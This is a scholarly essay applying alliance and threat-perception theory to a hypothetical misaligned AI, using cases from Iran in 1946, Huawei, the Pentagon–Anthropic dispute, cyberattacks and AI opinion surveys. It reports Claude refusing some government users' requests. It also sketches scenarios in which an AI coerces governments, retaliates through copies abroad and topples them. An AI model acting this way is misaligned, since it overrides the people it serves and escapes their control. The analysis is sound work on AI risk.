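The political scientist Steven David argued in 1991 that, for much of the Third World, the study of threats should focus on leaders rather than countries, because leaders often had more to fear from coups and rebellions than from invasion. In David's theory of omnibalancing, leaders weigh every threat to their own rule, from inside the country or outside. They rarely have the resources to resist all of them at once, so they may appease a less urgent enemy to concentrate on the most urgent one. Nakamura (2011), in *Who Protects Me from Whom?*, drew on this theory for a statistical study of how alliances form in the Third World.

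The resulting alignments can look strange. In 1977, Mengistu Haile Mariam had just taken control of Ethiopia's military government and faced several rebellions. He turned to the Soviet Union because it would supply the weapons he needed to survive, even though it had armed Somalia, Ethiopia's main enemy.

A leader can also do the reverse and seek help from a domestic group against a foreign power. Walt gives an example in a note to *Testing theories of alliance formation*. Before his overthrow in 1953, Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mossadegh sought support from the Tudeh, the country's communist party, to withstand British and American pressure. He did this although he had little sympathy for the Soviet Union, which backed the party.

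Omnibalancing allows for an AI that harms a country while helping its president. Suppose a president fears a coup, and an AI inside the government can identify the plotters and make sure the army gets paid. The president might protect the AI and give it more authority, even if the foreign ministry considered it the country's greatest danger. Another president might think the AI was more likely than any general to remove him, and accept a foreign rival's help against it. Walt's four factors, applied to the country as a whole, would not distinguish between these two cases.

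David's theory may apply less well to established democracies. Their leaders usually lose power by losing elections and can expect to live comfortably afterwards, so they have less reason to trade the country's safety for their own. But a very capable AI could weaken that distinction if even a secure prime minister came to depend on it and it could disable the government from within.

### Iran in 1946

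Iran after the Second World War is a useful case for comparing a nearby army with foreign influence inside a government, because it faced both from the Soviet Union. Britain and the Soviet Union had occupied the country in 1941. In July 1945, according to a document in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, secret Soviet instructions called for creating a separatist party in Azerbaijan, a province in northern Iran. That autumn, the Soviets handed out weapons there and sponsored large uprisings, according to the Encyclopaedia Iranica. The separatists soon had their own government and army.

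All foreign troops were supposed to leave Iran by 2 March 1946, but on that day Moscow announced only a partial withdrawal. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, returned from talks in Moscow a few days later and reported that Stalin would not give way on autonomy for Azerbaijan. On 24 March the Soviets promised to leave within six weeks. President Truman later boasted that his threats had been decisive, but *Soviets announce withdrawal from Iran*, an article on History.com, calls that unlikely and points to an agreement between Moscow and Tehran.

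The agreement promised the Soviets oil in northern Iran, but Qavam insisted that parliament would have to ratify it, and that Iran could not elect a parliament while Soviet soldiers were in the country. He had good reason to expect the deputies to reject the agreement, and they eventually did.

In August, after the troops had left, Qavam brought three members of the Tudeh into his cabinet. Walt thinks this was probably a tactical concession, since Qavam was also founding his own party to compete with the Tudeh in the coming elections. In *The Ambassador in Iran (Allen) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram dated 25 August, George Allen (1946) described a conversation in which Qavam admitted his disappointment with the new ministers. Qavam had hoped they would prove to be patriotic Iranians once they saw from the inside how Moscow treated Iran. They had kept to the Soviet line, and he now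 said that the Soviet embassy was clearly directing their party.

Qavam strongly implied that he was looking for a good reason to expel them. He also told Allen that keeping out Soviet infiltrators and guarding the capital against a Tudeh uprising were straining the budget. By late September he was considering a sharp change of policy. On 17 October he removed the Tudeh ministers, and in December Iranian troops retook Azerbaijan.

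The Soviet army's proximity seems to have made Qavam cautious and may have delayed his resistance. While the army occupied the north he offered Moscow oil, and even in October, by the Shah's account, he was afraid of how the Soviets would react if he dismissed the Tudeh ministers. The Tudeh's behaviour in office seems to have given him a reason to act, and he could dismiss its ministers, whereas he had no power over an army across the border.

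This reading depends on a few statements by people with something to gain. Qavam was talking to an ambassador whose help he wanted, so he had reason to emphasise the Soviet danger. The Shah's account makes him look resolute and Qavam timid. Several historians also give Allen much of the credit for the October decision, because in the week before it he had pressed both men to act. Since the Soviet Union was behind the army, the separatists and probably the Tudeh, it is impossible to say how Qavam would have treated any of them alone.

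The Shah's conduct fits omnibalancing better than it fits Walt's theory. In July his sister, Princess Ashraf, met Stalin and tried to win his support for her brother, and they argued about how much power the Shah still had amid the intrigues of Iran's government. The Shah himself wrote to Stalin in September, when a Soviet-backed government held one of his provinces. He may only have been trying to keep the peace with a dangerous neighbour, but he also had a powerful prime minister to worry about.

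A government that wanted to remove an embedded AI could be in Qavam's position. Cutting the AI off from one ministry would be an internal matter, like dismissing a minister. But if other copies could retaliate from outside the country, the government would hesitate, as Qavam did because of the Red Army. An AI that loses no strength over distance could pose this threat from anywhere.

### Huawei

The Tudeh alarmed Qavam because he thought it took orders from a foreign embassy. Several governments have had a similar worry about Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The supplier of a 5G mobile network has to maintain its hardware and software for years, so a country that buys one gives the supplier a lasting role in its infrastructure.

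The Australian security analyst Katherine Mansted set out the case against relying on such suppliers in *The Revenge of Geography in Cyberspace* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019). Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, so equipment that Chinese companies install abroad gives Beijing opportunities to spy, and leverage if relations with the buyer deteriorate. She cited an Australian count of 52 5G projects in 34 countries that involved Chinese technology companies.

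Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2018. The United States restricted American companies' dealings with the company in 2019. Britain first allowed Huawei a limited role, then in July 2020 banned new purchases and ordered operators to remove its 5G equipment by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut off much of Huawei's supply of chips, and British officials said they could no longer vouch for the security of the chips it would use instead.

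Huawei says it is a private company and would not spy for any government. Its defenders suspect Washington also wanted to hold back a commercial rival. The British body that inspected Huawei's products found serious engineering faults in 2019, but Britain's cybersecurity agency did not think the Chinese state was behind them. The governments that excluded the company were mostly guarding against what it might do in a crisis, which good behaviour in peacetime can't rule out.

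Distance from China is a poor predictor of which countries excluded Huawei. Britain and Australia, both far away, excluded it, while Thailand, which is much closer, kept using its equipment. India borders China and left Huawei out of its 5G trials in 2021, but that was a year after deadly fighting on the border. A country's existing quarrels with China and its ties to Washington explain these decisions better than distance does. A disputed border can still make a government suspicious of software by making it distrust the software's owner.

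### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An AI can alarm a government even when a domestic company owns it. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude, an AI system from the San Francisco company Anthropic, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

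Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had given the reasons in a memo. He argued that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for the company in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. A deployed model does not change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new model before it replaces the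 old one. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are opaque.

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. The law in that case also concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This second law covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing things government users asked for. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. In the majority's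 view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

The rulings disagree more about the government's motive than about the technology. A developer that cannot access a model after delivery can still influence its behavior through earlier training. The D.C. majority treated that influence as a risk, whereas the California court rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere after delivery. Lin also gave a milder account of a 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government stressed that the two designations were distinct actions under different statutes.

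The Pentagon's supporters reasonably argue that an army needs to know its tools will work, and that a supplier should not have a veto over its operations. Critics reply that the Pentagon could have bought another product. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government typically reserves the supply-chain-risk label for companies from adversary countries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in September, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary and that Congress had other kinds of threat in mind.

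On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

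Claude's presence in the Pentagon's systems can't alone explain why the Pentagon turned against it. Claude was already there in 2025, when the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The department had also given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it identified no supply-chain risk before March 2026. In Walt's terms, the Pentagon's view of Anthropic's intentions changed while the AI's proximity stayed the same. Presence was still necessary, because nobody at the Pentagon would have worried about Anthropic's intentions if the military had not been using its software.

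It is also uncertain how much fear was involved. Days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Government agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. If she is right, the case is mostly about punishing a critic. If the D.C. majority is right, the worry was real, but it was mainly that Claude might refuse to work, not that it would attack.

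### Blaming the host state

Qavam blamed the Soviet embassy for the Tudeh's behaviour, Western governments saw Beijing as the threat behind Huawei's equipment, and the Pentagon held Anthropic responsible for what Claude might refuse to do. In each case officials worried about a known owner in a known place. These cases are therefore poor evidence about a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it may not be acting for anyone. But they suggest that governments used to finding an owner behind a threat may look for one here too, and the most obvious candidate would be the state where the developer or most of the hardware is located.

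In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give reasons to take this seriously, although they write about an AI that a government controls. They consider what happens if the United States gets far ahead in developing AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Other governments might fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get what it wanted from everyone else indefinitely, and that it would use this advantage to threaten their survival. They might be tempted to attack first.

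Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but that fear of it could still cause a war. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect rivals to sabotage AI projects, are among those who think it most likely.

Patell and Guest argue that other countries have reason to fear the American government even though private companies develop this technology, because the government can buy what the companies make and may become more closely involved with them. Even if it doesn't, foreign governments may wrongly believe that it has. They cite research on reactions to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. DeepMind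 is based in London, so the military researchers seem to have gone by the nationality of its owner, Google.

A government could make the same mistake about a misaligned AI, which would make the host state look more threatening. Suppose all three governments in the earlier example, with its invented scores, decide that the AI is the hostile state's weapon. If they add the AI's threat level of 40 to the state's own, the state's rises from 60 to 100 in A, from 30 to 70 in B and from 12 to 52 in distant C. The threat level in C more than quadruples because C, which was fairly safe from the state's army at that distance, now believes the state can reach it through the AI.

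Other governments could sometimes reasonably hold a host state responsible for failing to control an AI, even if the host had never wanted the AI to cause harm. Mansted points out that states have power over the internet infrastructure and service providers on their territory, so the host might be able to inspect the AI, restrict it or shut part of it down.

The United States treated Afghanistan this way in 2001. The Taliban had not carried out the September 11 attacks, but they sheltered al-Qaeda and would not hand over its leaders on American terms, so the United States overthrew them. Some of the hijackers had planned the attacks while living in Hamburg, but nobody threatened Germany, which was an ally and cooperated with the investigation. Blame for an AI that ran in many countries might be just as uneven. Governments already hostile to the United States would be the most likely to see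 an American-built AI as an American weapon, while American allies might see an accident.

An innocent host state would find it hard to prove that it wasn't directing the AI. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, and identify two difficulties. The government may break its promise once doing so would bring enormous gains, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. A misaligned AI would add a third difficulty, because a government can't credibly promise how something it doesn't control will behave. It could truthfully say that the AI was not acting on its orders, but a government secretly directing the AI would say the same.

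Patell and Guest think uncertainty can help a state that wants to reassure its rivals. A rival that isn't sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage, or would abuse one, may need only a little reassurance to hold back from war. If an AI were already causing harm in the rival's ministries, uncertainty could instead make war more likely. The rival would have to decide whether to treat the country hosting the AI as an enemy or as another victim before it knew who, if anyone, controlled it. If it wrongly chose to attack, it might leave copies of the AI running elsewhere and lose the help of the government best placed to shut them down.

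## Evidence on distance and fear: cyberattacks and public attitudes to AI

Nobody can measure how governments feel about an AI without territory, because none exists yet. But hackers can already attack a distant country about as easily as a neighboring one, so studies of cyberattacks can suggest what happens to conflict and fear when distance no longer weakens an attacker. A large share of the world's population also already uses AI products, so opinion surveys can suggest whether people worry more or less about AI as it becomes part of their lives.

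### Who attacks whom

Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, expected states to use cyberattacks sparingly and mostly within their own regions. They tried to record every known cyber incident between rival states over those years, and found 110 incidents in 45 disputes. Only 20 of the 126 active rivalries involved any cyber conflict, and most of the disputes were regional. This suggests that neighbours don't fight only because they can reach each other, since cyberattacks don't depend on physical distance.

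This is weaker evidence about distance than it looks, because many rivalries are between states in the same region. Suppose that 100 (an invented figure) of the 126 rivalries were regional. We would then expect about 16 of the 20 rivalries with cyber conflict to be regional, even if distance had no effect on who used cyberattacks. Evidence for an effect of distance would have to show that cyber conflict is more regional than rivalry in general. The count also misses any attack that stayed secret.

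In later versions of the data, which cover 2000 to 2014, geography helps to predict which countries have cyber incidents with each other, and China's targets were mainly its neighbours. But the most frequent target was the United States, which is an ocean away from most of its rivals.

Another way to look for a local pattern is to draw a line between every two countries that came into conflict. The cyber incidents involved 26 countries, all connected in a single network. Physical conflicts between rivals involved 59 countries and formed eight separate networks, some of them tiny. Venezuela and Colombia, for example, clashed only with each other. A single network can consist entirely of neighbours, as it would if Pakistan clashed with India, India with China, and China with Japan, so the difference doesn't show that physical conflict is local and cyber conflict is global. The comparison is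 better evidence of who had the skills and the wish to use cyberattacks than of how far away their targets were.

To the extent that cyber conflict is regional, this is probably because states have most of their quarrels with their neighbours, often over land. Reach is an unlikely reason, since a hacker doesn't need to be close to the target. The attacks on Estonian websites in 2007, for example, came during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. This supports Vasquez's view that neighbours fight because of what they disagree about, and not just because they can reach each other.

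The regional pattern may therefore not apply to an AI without territory, which would have no borders to dispute or war dead to commemorate. It might instead come into conflict with governments anywhere that tried to shut it down or competed with it for chips and electricity.

### Attacks without armies

Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that people who fear cyberwar think too much about what attackers could do and too little about why they would do it. Pedestrians routinely walk in front of stopped cars, although any driver could kill them by pressing the accelerator. They are safe because the drivers have nothing to gain from hitting them. In Gartzke's view, the ability to do harm is so common that it is a poor guide to who will attack.

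States use force either to conquer, by taking and holding what they want, or to coerce, by threatening harm until the other side gives in. Gartzke thinks attacks over a network do both badly.

Cyberattacks are bad for conquest because the damage is usually temporary. Gartzke imagines that the Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor had carried bombs that disabled ships for a few hours, days or weeks instead of sinking them. The attack would have started a war with the United States but gained Japan almost nothing unless Japan was ready to follow it with an invasion. Similarly, an attacker that blacks out a city has to exploit the blackout by other means before engineers restore the power.

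Cyberattacks are bad for coercion because a threat needs to be believable. A state that claims it can switch off an enemy's phone network might be bluffing, and if it proves the claim, the enemy learns which weakness to repair. Gartzke calls these "use and lose" capabilities. He contrasts them with American stealth aircraft, which other countries knew about in the 1990s and still could not easily counter. Anonymity also makes coercion harder, because a government can't give in to an attacker it can't identify.

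Gartzke argues that cyberattacks have lasting effects mainly when armed forces follow them up. If Gartzke is right, distance still indirectly protects countries from cyberattacks, because a country has most to fear from states whose forces could reach it anyway. Gartzke therefore expects cyberwar to help strong states against weak ones and to do little to overturn the existing order.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine mostly supports his view. Political scientists Miguel Alberto Gomez and Ryan Shandler, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, describe how Ukrainian specialists kept critical systems running under Russian attack or moved quickly to new ones. Gomez and Shandler see little evidence that Russia's cyberattacks changed the situation on the ground.

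But Gartzke was writing about outsiders who break into systems that someone else runs. Parts of his argument would not apply to an AI that already ran a country's essential services.

The claim that damage is temporary depends on engineers being able to repair it. They can restore a power grid quickly because they know how it works and control it once the intruder is gone. If the AI itself had been running the grid, the damage would last until the country could replace the AI.

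The AI could also make its threats openly, because they wouldn't depend on a secret weakness. A gas supplier can warn a customer that it may close the pipeline, and the warning helps only if the customer can find gas elsewhere. An AI could make a similar threat about payments or hospital records. The threat would eventually expire, as Gartzke would expect, but a government that needed two years to build a replacement could be coerced during that time. Gartzke allows for such an exception when he says that cyberattacks would matter more if they could permanently alter the balance of power.

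Conquest would be harder. An AI might bring down a government by blocking payments to pensioners and soldiers, but it would then have to enforce its orders. Without machines that could do this, it would need people to work for it or an allied state with an army. In that case, Gartzke's point about physical force would still hold, and countries near the AI's allies would have more to fear than distant ones.

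Gartzke's argument about motive is the hardest to apply to an AI. Part of it still applies, since being able to shut down a bank does not give an AI a reason to do it. But pedestrians trust drivers because they know roughly what drivers want, and because drivers who run people over can go to prison. A government might know very little about what an AI wanted and have no obvious way to punish it. The government could accept Gartzke's distinction between ability and intention and still be afraid, because it could not judge the AI's intention.

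### A ransomware attack in Düsseldorf

The closest test of how distance affects people's feelings about a digital threat comes from Germany. On the night of 9 September 2020, ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them, disabled 30 servers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. Staff lost access to patients' records. The hospital sent a 78-year-old patient who needed emergency surgery to Wuppertal, about 30 km away, and she died soon afterwards. When the police told the hackers that they had hit a hospital, the hackers handed over the decryption key and disappeared.

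After a bombing, the effects are usually strongest among people near the site and weaken with distance. *Trust at Risk* (Gomez and Shandler, 2024) tests whether the same is true of a cyberattack, using a survey taken in the weeks after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital. The survey covered 707 people in the surrounding state, North Rhine-Westphalia. About 13% of them lived in the city, and the average distance from the hospital was 57 km. The study found the reverse pattern, with political trust highest among people close to the attack and lowest among those farther away.

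Gomez and Shandler suggest that people far from the hospital had no direct experience of the attack, so they relied on abstract ideas about what cyberattacks do, and these ideas did not match what had happened. Shandler said in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) that people imagine something much worse than the reality, and that "it's the lack of information that scares them". Other results from the Düsseldorf survey fit this explanation. People who knew that the attack had happened had less confidence in the government than people who didn't, but those who also knew the details felt less dread.

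The explanation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. It took place only after the attack, so people in Düsseldorf, the state capital, may have already trusted the government more before it. All the respondents lived in one German state, so "far away" means a different town rather than a different country.

A bigger problem with applying the result to Walt's theory is that the survey measures distance from the victim, while Walt's proximity is distance from the threatening power. German officials eventually concluded that the hackers were Russian, and Russia is about equally far from everyone in North Rhine-Westphalia. The survey therefore shows how people's reactions vary with their distance from the harm, but not with their distance from the attacker.

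A person's distance from an AI could be very different from their distance from the harm it does. An AI might run in every hospital in the world and do harm in only one, so everyone else would be close to the AI but far from the harm. If Gomez and Shandler are right, many of those people might be more alarmed than the patients and staff who saw what happened.

### Trust is not the opposite of fear

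Low trust in a government also differs from a strong sense of threat. Someone may be terrified of hackers but strongly trust the police, or consider hackers a minor nuisance and trust no one.

The survey's results on emotion show how the two can come apart. People who knew about the attack scored about 0.49 points higher for anger than people who didn't, and about 0.16 points higher for dread, on scales from 1 to 6. Each extra point of anger went with 0.135 points more confidence that the government could prevent future attacks, while each extra point of dread went with 0.37 points less. Multiplying these gives the effect of each emotion on confidence:

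anger: 0.49 × 0.135 ≈ +0.07

dread: 0.16 × (−0.37) ≈ −0.06

Because the effects almost cancel out, people could become both angrier and more fearful with little net effect on their trust in the government. A survey that measured only trust would therefore miss much of what they felt.

The overall loss of trust also looks smaller in these figures than in Gomez and Shandler's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which reports that 83% of respondents said they had lost some trust and that 32% had lost nearly all of it. Knowing about the attack was associated with only about 0.2 points less confidence on the six-point scale. Without a survey from before the attack, it is hard to say how much trust anyone lost.

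Experiments elsewhere have not found the same loss of trust. *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024) describes a study in which people in three countries saw simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attacks did not reduce their trust in the government's ability to protect them, and in the United States they increased it by making people angry. A simulation is less frightening than a real attack, but researchers could compare people who had seen the simulation with people who hadn't.

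In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) studied perceived threat itself by surveying the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. They found that how people interpreted the attack depended heavily on what they already thought about cyberattacks. The study is about preconceptions, not distance, but it suggests that two governments equally far from the same AI incident could draw opposite conclusions because one had always expected AI to be dangerous and the other had not.

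### Abstract dangers and familiar ones

Gomez and Shandler's explanation resembles construal-level theory, which psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think about distant things in abstract, general terms and about near things in concrete detail. Distance can be spatial, temporal, social (from people unlike ourselves) or hypothetical (from events that may never happen). For example, someone might think of a wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but think about the seating plan the day before.

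*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of work. It builds on political scientist Tom Casier's research on relations between the European Union and Russia. Officials who worked on trade, energy or student exchanges dealt directly with their Russian counterparts and thought about specific problems, while political leaders interpreted Russia's behaviour through broad ideas about what kind of country it was. Cooperation between officials could continue while the leaders' relationship collapsed, and it did little to improve the leaders' opinions. Max expects a similar split over advanced AI, in which engineers may agree on technical standards while their governments treat the technology as a contest for survival.

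A non-territorial AI might be physically near, running on a computer down the hall, but it would be distant in other ways, because it isn't human and a hostile takeover is a hypothetical event in the future. A clerk who used it every day might think of it as a tool for filling in customs forms, while the defence minister might think of it as a superintelligence. If Casier is right that concrete experience seldom changes abstract views, the clerk's good experiences would not reassure the minister much.

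However, construal-level theory does not imply that distant things are frightening. People who think about AI abstractly can imagine it curing cancer as easily as ending humanity. To explain the Düsseldorf result, we must also assume that most people's abstract idea of a cyberattack is negative. That seems fair, given how films portray hackers, but a similar assumption about AI would need its own evidence.

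Paul Slovic and other psychologists who study risk perception have found that people tend to fear dangers that are unfamiliar, outside their control and potentially catastrophic. Many people worry more about nuclear power than about driving, although driving kills far more people. If familiarity reduces fear, people might become calmer about an AI as it became more embedded in their country, even though it could then do them more harm.

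### Do people who use AI worry about it less?

Surveys from 2025 seem to support this prediction. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey in 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. In many of the countries, concern was less common among people who were online almost constantly. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. People who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to be excited. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

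These comparisons don't show that exposure to AI reduces worry, because people who are always online differ from other people in many ways. The most obvious is age. Only 18% of Greeks aged 18 to 34 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those aged 50 and over. Suppose that worry depended on nothing but age, that nine in ten of the constantly online Greeks were in the younger group, and that eight in ten of the rest were in the older group. Leaving out the people in between, the shares who were concerned would be:

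constantly online: (0.9 × 18%) + (0.1 × 59%) ≈ 22%

online less often: (0.2 × 18%) + (0.8 × 59%) ≈ 51%

The result is very close to the real figures of 20% and 52%, even though internet use has no effect in the example. The shares of young and old are invented, and young people may in fact be less worried because they spend more time online. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

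Changes over time are more informative, and in the United States they point in the opposite direction. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 49% of them used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. In another Pew survey that June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

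The table shows the share of Americans in each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Concern rose in every group between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI widely known. After that, it rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Young adults use chatbots the most, at 66% according to AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*, yet 48% of them expect AI to harm society. This suggests that familiarity does not reliably reduce worry.

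The figures make it hard to argue that people stop worrying about AI once they are used to it, but they don't prove that using chatbots makes people anxious. People under 30 are also starting their careers, and may worry that AI will take the jobs they want. The people in the group have also changed, since someone who was 27 in 2021 is now in the next age group.

Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). But an Ipsos survey of 32 countries (2026) found that attitudes had changed little since 2023.

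Pew asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, which hides how strongly they feel either. Ipsos found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI, at 52%, and also the most likely to be excited, at 56%. Exposure may strengthen both feelings, which could partly explain why one survey finds young people keen on AI and another finds them worried.

AI experts, the group with the most exposure to AI, are much more positive about it. In a 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts know far more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, often for a good salary, and people who thought it was terrible would mostly have chosen other work. The public's views also varied with how AI is used. In the same survey,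 44% expected AI to benefit medical care and only 23% expected it to benefit jobs, so people who are close to an AI may have very different reasons to fear it depending on its use.

Comparisons between countries give conflicting evidence on whether people near the AI industry fear it less. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* describes a 2021 poll in 121 countries that found optimism about AI in technology hubs and distrust in low-income regions, which suggests that proximity reduces fear. But the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and by 2025 it was among the most concerned of the 25 countries in Pew's survey, so living in the AI's main host state evidently doesn't reassure people.

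The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* notes that Israel and South Korea were the only countries in that survey where concern did not outweigh excitement. Both have dangerous neighbours, which might explain the result if people facing more urgent threats worry less about AI. But concern did outweigh excitement in Poland, which borders Russia's Kaliningrad region, and the large technology industries in Israel and South Korea could explain their enthusiasm just as well.

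### The public and the government

None of these surveys included a question about an AI that might act against a country. According to the Economics Observatory, people commonly worry about jobs, privacy, human skills and false information. Someone who fears that AI will make children lazy counts as concerned, but hasn't identified a threat in Walt's sense. The surveys also measure feelings about a technology in general rather than feelings towards a particular actor, which are the subject of Walt's theory.

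When surveys ask about particular actors, reputation seems to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Many of the countries were European, so closeness to the EU may have contributed to its lead, but it can't explain why the United States was trusted more than China.

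Governments may not share their citizens' views. Officials have access to intelligence reports, think about rival states as part of their job and may want AI for their own armies. An elected government has to take voters' worries seriously, but it might respond by protecting jobs without treating AI as a danger to national security.

There is little evidence about what officials themselves fear. The closest recent survey is a poll of experts and leaders from government, business and universities, which the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses to rank global risks. Respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation (the use of trade, investment and other economic tools against rival countries) first, both for the immediate future and for the next two years. But they were judging the AI systems of 2025, and most of them don't run governments, so their ranking is weak evidence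 of how a cabinet would rank an AI that could switch off its power grid.

An experiment could test the effect of proximity more directly. Researchers could give officials in several countries the same account of an AI that had disabled a hospital, and randomly vary three details: whether the AI ran on hardware at home or abroad, whether the hospital was at home or abroad, and how many of the country's own services depended on the AI. The officials would rate how threatening the AI seemed and rank it among their country's other threats. If those who read that the hardware was at home were more alarmed, even though the AI could do the same things from abroad, nearness itself would be frightening.

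## Responding to a threat with no front line

A government can see a threat clearly and still not oppose it. In September 1938 Hitler was threatening Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. Christensen and Snyder (1990) point out in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that conquering the Czechs would have tied up most of the German army and left France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany's fortifications were only 5% complete. But Britain offered no help, and France did not fight. When France declared war over Poland a year later, Germany had 11,283 bunkers on that frontier, up from 517.

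Geography therefore affects how threatening a power looks, what governments can do about the threat, and who responds.

### What distance does for an alliance

When an army is preparing to invade, a map shows which countries are in its way. Those countries have the strongest reason to resist, and their allies know where to send troops. Countries farther away can help in relative safety. Before the United States entered the Second World War, its factories were building aircraft and tanks for Britain, beyond the range of German bombers.

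Distance also lets countries leave the fighting to others. Britain had the Channel and a powerful navy, so in 1914 it initially committed only about four divisions and relied on the French and Russian armies to do most of the fighting. It changed this policy decisively only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to collapse. In 1939 Stalin expected France to hold out against Germany for a long time, weakening both and leaving the Soviet Union relatively stronger, but France fell in six weeks.

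Christensen and Snyder reject the idea that states oppose an aggressor when they expect to be its first target and pass the buck when they expect another country to be, because Russia did the opposite before the First World War. In 1910 its generals thought that Germany would attack Russia first in a war over the Balkans, but they resisted a closer alliance with France. Within a few years they had decided that Germany would attack France first, and they committed themselves to a hasty offensive to help the French. The offensive ended in the destruction of an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

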